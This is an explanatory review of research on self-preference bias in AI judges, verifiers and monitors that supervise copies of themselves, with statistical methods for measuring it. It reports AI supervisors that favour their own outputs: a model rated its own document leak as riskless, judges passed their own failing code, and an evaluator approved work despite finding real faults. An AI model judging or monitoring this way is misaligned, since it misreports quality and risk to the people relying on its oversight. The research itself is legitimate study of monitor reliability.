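# Self-preference in AI-on-AI supervision: do models judge, improve or oversee copies of themselves better than other models?

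## When is one AI model supervising a copy of itself?

Self-preference in AI supervision is the tendency of an AI model to treat its own work more favourably than comparable work by other models when checking it. Developers now use AI for much of this checking, such as reviewing programs or marking exam answers that AI models wrote. Often the same model writes the work and checks it. Researchers disagree about how much self-preference distorts the results, partly because they use similar names for different measurements.

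### Weights, context and sampling

A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which tokens are likely to follow a given text. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed and are the same for every user, but the context varies. The context is the text the model processes in a particular run: its instructions, the conversation so far and, in Anthropic's coding tools, every file the model has read and the output of every command. A run that starts with an empty context contains nothing that another run wrote.

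A "copy" of a model is usually another run on the same weights, not a separate file on a second machine. A developer can have thousands of these runs going at once.

Different contexts are one reason why two runs of a model can disagree. Sampling is the other. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how much chance there is in the draw. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability of token $i$ with score $z_i$:

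$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model judging an answer must choose between two tokens, "correct" with a score of 2 and "incorrect" with a score of 1. It writes "correct" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The verdict can therefore change between runs even with the same weights and question. Each token also becomes part of the context for the next one, so a different draw early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

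Runs of the same model on the same prompt can differ even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, that may be enough to change which one the software picks.

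These differences are sizable when the task is a matter of judgment. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% consistency for one model across repeated trials at a temperature of 1, compared with 76% agreement between different models. A copy seems to be closer to the original than another model is, but some of the disagreement in any comparison is noise, and a single run per item can't separate that noise from real differences between the models.

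### Four supervising roles

A judge is a model that scores or ranks answers. For example, a company with two versions of a customer-service chatbot might use a judge to decide which version gave the more helpful reply, since helpfulness has no answer key. A verifier only checks whether a given answer is correct, as when a student pastes in a solved equation and asks whether the solution is right. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), verifiers gave such yes-or-no verdicts on problems ranging from school mathematics to Sudoku.

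A monitor rates the risk of another model's actions or decides whether to allow them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model reviews each command before it runs and blocks any that look risky. A monitor could also check an email assistant's actions, such as forwarding a contract to an outside address, before they happen.

An optimiser model tries to raise a task model's score by rewriting its prompts or its harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent. If a shop's support bot keeps promising refunds that the shop doesn't give, an optimiser model can read the failed conversations and rewrite the bot's instructions. Claude does something similar when a Claude Code user asks it to write the system prompt (the standing instructions) for a subagent, a helper run that takes on a side task.

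The two models in these roles don't have to be the same. When they are, the most common reason is probably convenience. In Inspect, a toolkit for testing AI models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model under test grades itself unless the tester names another grader, according to the *Model Grading* section of AISI's documentation. Similarly, a subagent in Claude Code runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it unless the user chooses otherwise, according to Anthropic's documentation.

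Cost can also lead a developer to use a copy of the same model. A "fork" in Claude Code is a subagent that begins with the whole conversation so far. It reuses computation already stored for that text, so it is cheaper than a fresh subagent on a task that needs the same background. But cost can also lead a developer to choose a different model, and the same documentation suggests sending side tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper Claude model.

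Sometimes a model supervises a copy of itself because no stronger model is available. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes a harness in which one agent plans an application, one builds it and one tests it. An engineer there ran it on Claude Opus 4.5 because that was the company's best coding model at the time. Anyone who already uses the best model for the work has to check its output with a copy, a weaker model, or a rival's model of about the same strength.

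### Kinds of pairing

In a same-model pairing, the supervisor and the supervised model have the same weights. A same-family pairing consists of two different models from one developer's line, such as a large and a small version of Llama. A cross-family pairing consists of models from different lines, usually from different developers.

Product names don't reliably show whether a model is working with a copy of itself or with another model from the same family. When a Claude Code user with an ordinary subscription holds the main conversation with the model Fable, the built-in subagent that searches the code runs on an Opus model. Both are called Claude, but they are different models from the same family. Studies also define families differently. Lu and colleagues treat a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and its post-trained version, which has had further training to follow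 instructions or to reason, as two families, so some of their cross-family pairs share a developer and most of their training. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested large and small models from four lines, but no judge scored its own output, so its results shouldn't be cited as evidence about copies.

Sharing weights is also different from sharing a conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's ratings of the same action when it appeared in the assistant's own turn and when it appeared in a new conversation as text from the user. In an extreme case, Claude Opus 4 rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. The weights were identical both times, so the rater and the author being the same model can't by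 itself explain the drop.

It helps to keep the word "copy" for a run in a separate context, and to describe a model that looks back at its own turn as reviewing its own work. Anthropic recommends a separate context for code review, so that the reviewer sees only the changed lines and the criteria, not the reasoning behind the change. A fork is harder to classify because it is a new run that starts with everything in the original's context. Even a fresh context doesn't make a copy independent. The engineer who built the three-agent harness found that separating the builder from the evaluator left some of the leniency in place, though a separate evaluator was much easier to tune towards scepticism.

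### Favour, accuracy and performance

People often treat three separate questions as one: whether a supervisor favours its copy, whether it judges the copy's work more accurately than other models' work, and whether the copy performs better under it than under another supervisor. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

A judge that favours its own model by adding two points to every answer from that model can still rank those answers correctly. A developer could therefore use it to pick the best of ten drafts from that model, but it would be unreliable for choosing between that model and a competitor.

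*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had three models check their own and one another's answers for false claims that the experimenters had tried to induce. Judges caught these errors about equally often whether or not the answer came from their own model; the difference was half a percentage point, well within the margin of error. But when an answer had avoided the false claim, judges were less likely to flag it if it came from their own model. Counting flags alone would therefore make the judges look lenient towards their copies, even though they caught their copies' real errors about as often as other models' errors.

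Accuracy and performance separate just as easily. Lu and colleagues measure what a verifier contributes with a quantity they call verifier gain:

$$\text{Gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}$$

Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The gain is the improvement that a system approaches if the solver, the model that answers the questions, keeps trying until the verifier accepts. If a solver is right 95% of the time and the verifier accepts everything, the verifier's verdicts are 95% accurate but its gain is zero. If the solver is right half the time and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, its verdicts are only 80% accurate, but 80% of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of 30 points over the solver alone.

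Even a lenient supervisor can help. Early versions of the evaluator in Anthropic's harness would find a real fault and then reason their way to approving the work anyway. After several rounds of tuning, the full harness built a video-game maker in which the game could be played, while a single agent given the same one-sentence request built one whose central feature was broken. This is only one demonstration, and the harness cost more than twenty times as much as the single agent. The harness also had a planner, so the evaluator may not explain all of the improvement. The demonstration didn't compare the evaluator with one from another model family, so it is evidence that supervision can help, but not that a copy is the best supervisor.

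### The self-pairing effect

Some supervisors are more generous or more capable than others, and some supervised models do better work. To test whether it matters that the supervisor and the supervised model are the same, we have to remove both differences. We can do this with a square table, in which every model supervises itself and all the others. For example, models A and B could each score both models' answers out of ten.

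| | Answers by A | Answers by B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 |
| Judge B | 7 | 7 |

The same-model cells, 8 and 7, average 7.5, and the other two, 6 and 7, average 6.5. The 1-point difference is the self-pairing effect. A's answers also score higher overall, averaging 7.5 across both judges compared with 6.5 for B's. This doesn't affect the difference, because each model's answers appear once in the same-model cells and once in the others. The same is true of each judge. If judge A scored both answers one point higher, giving 9 and 7 instead of 8 and 6, the two averages would be 8 and 7, still 1 point apart.

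Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, writes the general version for $k$ models as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the result when supervisor $j$ meets the work of model $i$, $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ is the general quality of the work, $b_j$ is the general tendency of the supervisor, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is left over. The bracket equals 1 when the two models are the same and 0 otherwise. In a complete table the best estimate of $\gamma$ is simply the mean of the $k$ same-model cells minus the mean of the $k(k-1)$ others. With a cell missing, some model counts for more on one side than on the other and the simple subtraction no longer works. The entries needn't be judges' scores. They can be a verifier's accuracy or a task model's results under different optimiser models, and then $\gamma$ answers the question about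 accuracy or the one about performance.

Comparing two scores from the same judge doesn't separate self-preference from answer quality. Judge A gives its own answers 8 and B's answers 6, but one point of that gap is due to A's better work. Judge B gives both sets of answers 7 because its preference for its own answers offsets their lower quality. Awuni and colleagues found the same problem. Within each judge's row, the Qwen family appeared to favour its relatives by 0.160 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Yi family not at all (-0.004). When they held the answering family fixed and compared judges, both came out at 0.076.

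Their judges had to divide a fixed amount of credit between two answers, so none could give high scores to both. When judges can give any score, comparing their scores for one model's answers can make a lenient judge look biased toward its own family. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, the judge Llama 4 Maverick scored its own family's answers much higher than the other judges did. But it was lenient with every model, and after adjusting for that leniency, its measured preference for its own family was slightly negative.

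Chance can also produce a gap, especially in small tables. Żatuchin applied the method to an experiment in which five models chose between product descriptions written by people and by the same five models. On average, the judges picked the model's text over the human's in 78.8% of same-model trials and 77.5% of the others. To test whether chance could explain this 1.3-point gap, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of matching each writer with a separate judge as its "self", and 29 of them produced a gap at least as large. The toy example's two-by-two table allows only two such matchings, too few to rule out chance on its own.

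It also can't show which model is responsible. Suppose that A and B write equally good answers, that judge B is a point more generous than judge A, and that judge A adds two points to its own answers while judge B adds none. Judge A would still give 8 and 6, and judge B would still give 7 and 7. The 1-point effect is an average over the two models, so one of them may account for all of it.

Showing that a positive effect is bias also requires comparing the scores with ground truth, such as an answer key, test results or careful human ratings. If the answers in the table deserve 7 and 6, both judges overrate their own model by a point. If they deserve 8 and 7, both judges rate their own model correctly and underrate the other, perhaps because each can follow only its own style of argument. The comparison also has to allow for judges that use the scale differently from people. *Play Favorites*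 (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) therefore first estimates each judge's general leniency and its sensitivity to human ratings, then counts as self-bias only the extra score that the judge still gives its own answers.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results whose interpretation changes when a reference verdict is added. Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers better than those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while Llama put Qwen ahead in 50.0%, a self-pairing effect of 2.3 percentage points. But the reference verdict, which pooled three other strong models, put Qwen ahead in 54.5%. By that standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama overrated its own, putting itself ahead in 50.0% of comparisons rather than 45.5%. Qwen's shortfall of 2.2 points may not be real, because the reference matched human annotators 74% of the time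 in a check on 100 comparisons between the same Llama model and a smaller version of it.

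## Do AI judges rate their own answers too highly?

The first well-known report of self-preference bias was inconclusive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues compared chatbots' win rates under AI judges with their win rates under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people gave it, and for Anthropic's Claude-v1 the difference was about 25%. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to say whether the bias was real. A year later, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models preferred their own news summaries to those of other models, and linked this to an ability to recognise their own text.

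The main difficulty in such experiments is that a strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. If GPT-4 compared its answers with a much weaker model's, it would choose its own nearly every time even if it judged perfectly. Most of the research since then has been about telling this justified preference apart from bias.

### Questions with known answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with verifiable answers. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programming tasks. Each comparison ran twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. To separate deserved from undeserved self-preference, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one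 answer was correct.

Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a math problem, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time, and the figure for a Llama model of similar size was 95%. On the other two kinds of task, the figures were between 81% and 89%. Models that did better on a task were also better at judging answers to it.

The results look much worse when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of these pairs in mathematics and 73% in the knowledge test. Stronger models tended to do this at a higher rate than weaker ones, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

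These findings are compatible because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's in 1,000 pairs, each with exactly one correct answer, and its own is correct in 960. If it chooses its own answer in 950 of those pairs and in 34 of the other 40, then 97% of its self-preference is deserved (950 of 984). But when its own answer is wrong, it still chooses it 85% of the time (34 of 40). The first figure matters more for getting a ranking right overall, and the second for catching a strong model's rare failures.

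### How much of the preference is about the self?

A judge that couldn't solve a problem may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, not because it favours itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by rerunning four earlier experiments, including those by Panickssery and by Chen, Wei and their colleagues. Wherever a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer and measured how likely the judge was to vote for the replacement. They counted as self-preference only how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own answer than for the replacement.

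Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured bias remained, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant self-preference. In some, the judge favored other models' answers instead. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49% chance of winning and other models' inferior summaries about 67%.

Judges varied widely around this average, and the larger ones often kept more of their bias. On the knowledge test, the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, with 3 billion weights, preferred its own wrong answers to other models' wrong answers by only 2.8 percentage points. The gap grew with each increase in size and reached 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B, nearly a third of what the uncorrected measure showed. The result for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 50 questions, because strong models give few wrong answers. Still, developers mostly want strong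 models as judges, so the 10% average probably understates the problem for them.

What the correction should remove depends on what we want to measure. If a judge makes the same mistake as another model, it will vote for that model's wrong answer as readily as for its own, and the correction will show no self-preference. This is right if we want to know whether authorship matters. But a leaderboard that uses this judge would still favor the judge's own model, even if the judge treated every wrong answer to a given question alike. This is because the judge misses errors on exactly the questions that its own model gets wrong, whereas a rival's errors are often on questions that the judge gets right.

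### Yes-or-no criteria

Some evaluators give the judge a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "the reply contains no commas", to leave less room for taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether this removes self-preference. The study measured how often each of twelve judges marked a criterion as met when the answer objectively failed it. It then divided each judge's rate of such errors on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models. The ratio is 1 if the judge treats both alike, even if it is lenient with both.

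On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the program had to pass. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when judging its own program as when judging another model's. The ratio was 6 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from the same developer, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while four of the twelve judges had ratios close to or below 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio may be this large partly because it made very few errors on other models' programs.

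Another possible explanation is that models that are better at programming write bugs that are harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often the twelve judges misjudged them. Among programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15. Harder bugs therefore seem to explain some of the effect, but not most of it.

The effect was much weaker on IFEval, where the criteria are simple instructions about the form of a reply. Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of those were statistically clear. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a margin of error from 0.48 to 2.53. It seems that objective criteria don't prevent self-preference, but that its size depends heavily on what the judge has to check.

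### Reference scores

Most tasks given to AI judges have no answer key, so researchers must estimate quality another way. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues subtract the pooled verdict of three other strong models from the judge's own. By this measure, bias fell sharply as judges got larger. The smallest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answers over those of a 70-billion-weight Llama model 41.7 percentage points too often, while the 14-billion-weight version did so only 2.1 points too often.

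This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models defend their mistakes more. Part of the explanation is again the denominator, because the subtraction averages over all answers and strong models have fewer bad ones. The smallest model's score may also have little to do with self-preference. Its answers rarely deserve to beat those of a model more than a hundred times its size, so if it guessed, it would choose its own answers about half the time and look heavily biased. Roytburg and colleagues found this pattern when they reran the experiment. The smallest Qwen model gave its own inferior answers a 49.8% chance of winning and other models' inferior answers almost the same chance.

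For judges that give scores, Spiliopoulou and colleagues allow for leniency and sensitivity with a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences on a score at the same time:

$$\tilde S_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j\,[m=j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[m\neq j,\ F(m)=F(j)] + \eta_d + \epsilon_{idmj}$$

The left side is the score that judge $j$ gives to model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ on quality dimension $d$, such as completeness. $S_{idm}$ is the average score from three human raters for that answer and dimension. $\beta_j$ measures how closely the judge follows the human score, and $\delta_j$ measures how generous the judge is in general. The bracket after $\gamma_j$ equals 1 only when the judge wrote the answer, so $\gamma_j$ is the self-preference bias. The next bracket equals 1 only when another model in the judge's family $F(j)$ wrote the answer,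 so $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is the family bias. The remaining terms are a common starting level $\alpha$, an adjustment $\eta_d$ for each dimension, and the leftover error $\epsilon_{idmj}$.

For example, suppose the only terms are quality and self, with $\beta_j = 0.8$ and $\gamma_j = 0.25$. If two answers have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. The gap is 0.25 whenever the two answers are equally good.

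The researchers applied this to 5,364 answers from nine models. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models barely did so, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own, mainly on whether an answer stayed faithful to the source text. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. A bias of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

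The method relies on human scores to measure quality. If raters miss some of what makes an answer good, the regression may count real quality as bias. A judge and its own model could also share a preference that people don't have. The researchers checked one such preference, for long answers, and adjusting for it barely changed the results. The results also held when they replaced the human scores with scores from AI judges in other families.

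Another approach is to compare only answers of about equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 prompts. They then paired answers whose average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models judged pairs that included its own answer, and a choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer in both orders. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the judge chose a given answer in both orders when both answers came from other models.

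Eight of the 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no clear tendency. At one extreme, LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. At the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

This is the strongest evidence against a universal self-preference, but it has weaknesses. The two reference judges agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66), so some of the "equal" pairs surely weren't equal. If the reference judges overrated a model's answers, that model would seem too hard on itself even if it judged fairly. The baseline also corrects for how often a judge reaches a firm verdict, but not for which features it favors in an answer. A judge that uses bullet points and rates them highly would count as self-preferring, even if it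 rated them just as highly in other models' answers.

The direction of the bias may also depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge hardest on its own answers in these general chat comparisons, but it was also 1.8 times as likely to overlook failed tests in its own programs. A model's bias score on one kind of task probably won't carry over to another.

### The medical study

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested more recent models on 620 medical questions that practising US doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical information platform. Eight models answered every question, and each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without being told who wrote them. The models also scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

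The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. Because all eight judges rank the same answer, a good answer doesn't look like bias. Ranking also prevents a generous judge from putting every answer near the top. The average of this measure over the judges is the self-pairing effect, measured in ranks.

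Every judge placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average (margin of error 1.18 to 1.26). The first two columns of numbers in the table are calculated from the study's mean ranks and win rates, and a lower-numbered place is better.

| Model | Average place from the other judges | Average place from itself | Answer Rank Bias | Own score minus other judges' score (0–5) |
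|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The two Qwen models both ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, but win rates alone would not reveal this bias. Their answers came first in under 1% of all judgments, and even the Qwen models ranked their own answers below most of the others.

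Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 places isn't good evidence that it is fairer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The other judges already put Claude's answers in second place on average, and Claude put them first almost every time, so it could hardly have favoured itself more. GPT-5.6 Sol had far more room to move its own answers up.

Scores and rankings sometimes give opposite results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. This is probably because Terra scores everything strictly. Ansari and colleagues rely on ranks to avoid this problem, since strict and generous judges must all assign the same eight places.

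The judges must have overrated their own answers by about one place on average. The eight places in a ranking average 4.5, whatever the correct order is, but the judges ranked their own answers 3.4 on average. We can't tell from this how the error divides among the judges. Any single judge might be right about its own answers and the others wrong, and Ansari and colleagues can't settle this yet because their review by physicians is incomplete.

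The bias persisted under several changes. Without the scoring criteria, on a sample of 100 questions, it averaged 1.26 places, but for Qwen 3.8 27B it was no longer clearly above zero. It was positive in all medical specialties, from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, and the differences between specialties could easily be due to chance. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly. But each model answered each question, and each judge ranked the answers, only once, so the study can't show how much the results would vary on a second run.

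The researchers also had the eight models play the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a ninth model as the patient. The average bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and didn't clearly depend on the length of the conversation. Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations ranked first overall when the judges saw only the first two turns, but last when they saw all eight. At every length, Qwen ranked its own consultations higher than the other judges did.

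### Preference within families

A judge that favours its own answers may also favour those of other models in its family. Awuni and colleagues give the cleanest estimate of this effect, because none of their judges saw its own output. Over 9,312 comparisons, a model family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in the same family than from judges in other families. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. In a subset of 248 comparisons where two human annotators agreed on a verdict, the effect was almost unchanged after accounting for that verdict.

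Other evidence on families is more mixed. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a family bias in the GPT and Claude judges, but not in Llama or Mistral. Llama also had the smallest lift in the comparisons by Awuni and colleagues. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, two Llama 4 judges were stricter with their own failures than with those of unrelated models. Llama models therefore seem to have less of this bias than most, though the studies tested different versions of Llama on different tasks.

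HealthBench also shows how easily high scores for a related model can be mistaken for family preference. Its criteria include matters of taste such as tone, so each judge was compared with the majority vote of five large judges. With each judge's general leniency taken into account, Gemma 3 27B overrated the small Gemma 3 4B by 4.4 points out of 100, but an unrelated Qwen judge overrated it by 4.9. There is stronger evidence that GPT-5 favours itself, since it overrated its own answers by 4.6 points and no other judge overrated them by more than 2.

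In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it can't separate a judge's preference for its own answer from its preference for its family. But if the figure is a plain average and the judges had favoured only their own answers, including their rankings of the other model in the family should have roughly halved the effect, to about 0.6 places. It didn't shrink, which suggests that the judges favoured the other model's answers nearly as much as their own.

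Models can be related without sharing a brand. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Twelve models wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and scored one another's captions, producing 1.29 million scores. The researchers first put every judge's average scores on a common scale, so that lenient and strict judges could be compared. They then did the same for the scores each caption writer received, so that writers of good captions had no advantage. After both steps, a score above zero means that a judge rates a model's captions more favourably than the average judge does.

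All twelve models had bias scores above zero for their own captions, whether or not the judges could also see captions written by people. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, which mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture, while most of the other judges scored that caption below their usual level. GPT-4o was among the least biased. These scores only show how biased a judge is relative to the others, not how many points a model gains by judging itself.

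Four of the 12 models contain a Qwen language model, though not all four come from Qwen's developer. Nine of the 12 scores these four gave one another were above zero, the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, likewise favoured two successors that reuse some of its parts or training data. Koyama and colleagues also found strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, but couldn't explain it because GPT-4o's training data isn't public.

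A family preference of a few points can change a ranking. Awuni and colleagues found that their 6.7-point lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard. The typical gap was about 1 point. In their own experiment, changing which families were on the panel of judges changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons. The order of the answers had an even larger effect, as judges shown the same two answers in the opposite order picked a different winner 55.4% of the time.

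## What makes a judge favour its own answers?

The judges in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues weren't told which model wrote each answer, so they must have favoured their own answers because of something in the content or style.

A judge may favour its own answers because it recognises them as its own. If so, judges that are better at picking out their own text should be more biased, and a judge that can't pick it out shouldn't be biased at all. Another explanation is familiarity. A model usually assigns a higher probability to its own text than to other writers' text, and it may give high scores to any text that it finds probable. In that case, it should favour another model's answer just as much when it assigns that answer the same probability. The judge may also be influenced by who it believes wrote the answer. Telling it "you wrote this" should then raise the score of any answer,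 whoever wrote it.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and recognising a text is one way to form a belief about its author. There is also less bias to explain than the early experiments suggested, since most of it disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues reran them.

### Recognition

The recognition explanation goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to a summary of the same article by another model or a person. In separate runs, they asked the model which summary it had written and which was better. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from those written by people, but not from the two GPT models' summaries.

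Next, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on examples of a single task. After training on summaries of 500 articles, both models picked out their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The researchers made several versions of each model in this way and plotted recognition against self-preference. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the points lay close to a straight line.

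The correlation could have arisen in other ways. The training might have improved the models' writing, so that they recognised their own summaries by their quality, but judges slightly preferred the summaries the models had written before the training. Any fine-tuning might also have had the same effect. To check this, the researchers trained other versions to compare summaries by length, number of vowels or readability, and some to answer at random or always give the same answer. These versions followed the same linear relationship.

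That last result is hard to interpret. Recognition and preference move together even when the training has nothing to do with recognition, but we'd also expect this if a third factor drives both. For example, a model trained to notice length might use length both to guess the author and to choose the better summary. Panickssery and colleagues say their experiments support the causal claim without establishing it. Another weakness is that the two models they fine-tuned were inconsistent judges to begin with. When the summaries swapped places, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference 58% of the time and Llama 2 89%.

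Later tests cast doubt on whether models recognise their own text at all. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had models write "security questions" whose answers might reveal which model wrote them. None of the ten models tested could consistently pick out its own answers. The models seemed to pick the answer they rated best, and they tended to agree on which models wrote the best answers.

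*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500, and then every model classified every text as its own or not. On average, they were right 82% of the time for the short texts and 72% for the long ones. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time, since each model wrote a tenth of the texts. When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. For the long texts, 98% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often associated good writing with those two families.

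A model that recognises its own text may be relying on a cue as simple as length. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), Llama 3 8B could often tell its own text from other models' text. Most of this ability disappeared when the texts were the same length, though the model could still tell its own text from human writing.

The models may still have information about authorship despite these failures. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) points out that programs trained for the purpose can identify which model wrote a text with high accuracy, so the texts do contain clues. A model may also be reluctant to claim a text. GPT-5 almost never answered "yes" in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, and in one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. Similarly, GPT-4 hardly ever claimed one of the news summaries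 when it saw the summary on its own, but it did well when it had to choose between two.

Models may react to their own text in ways that their answers to such questions don't reveal. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models were more confident about the next token when continuing their own responses than when continuing another model's. The models could also say whether a response was their own, but this ability relied on a different internal mechanism. The text in these experiments was in the model's own turn of the conversation, whereas a judge usually reads an answer as part of a prompt. That difference may matter because, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model can detect words that someone else has put into its turn by comparing them with what it had been about to write. A judge in a fresh context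 was never about to write the answer it is judging, although it might work out how it would have answered.

Pombal and colleagues have the best evidence that recognition still matters in newer judges. They asked nine judges whether they had written each answer, then measured self-preference separately for the answers the judges claimed and those they didn't. On the programming problems, judges marked failed tests as passed 1.88 times as often in the programs they claimed as in unrelated models' programs. For their own programs that they didn't claim, the ratio was 0.72, so they were stricter than with unrelated models. The difference was smaller for the medical conversations (1.01 and 0.78) and unclear for simple instructions (1.16 and 1.09).

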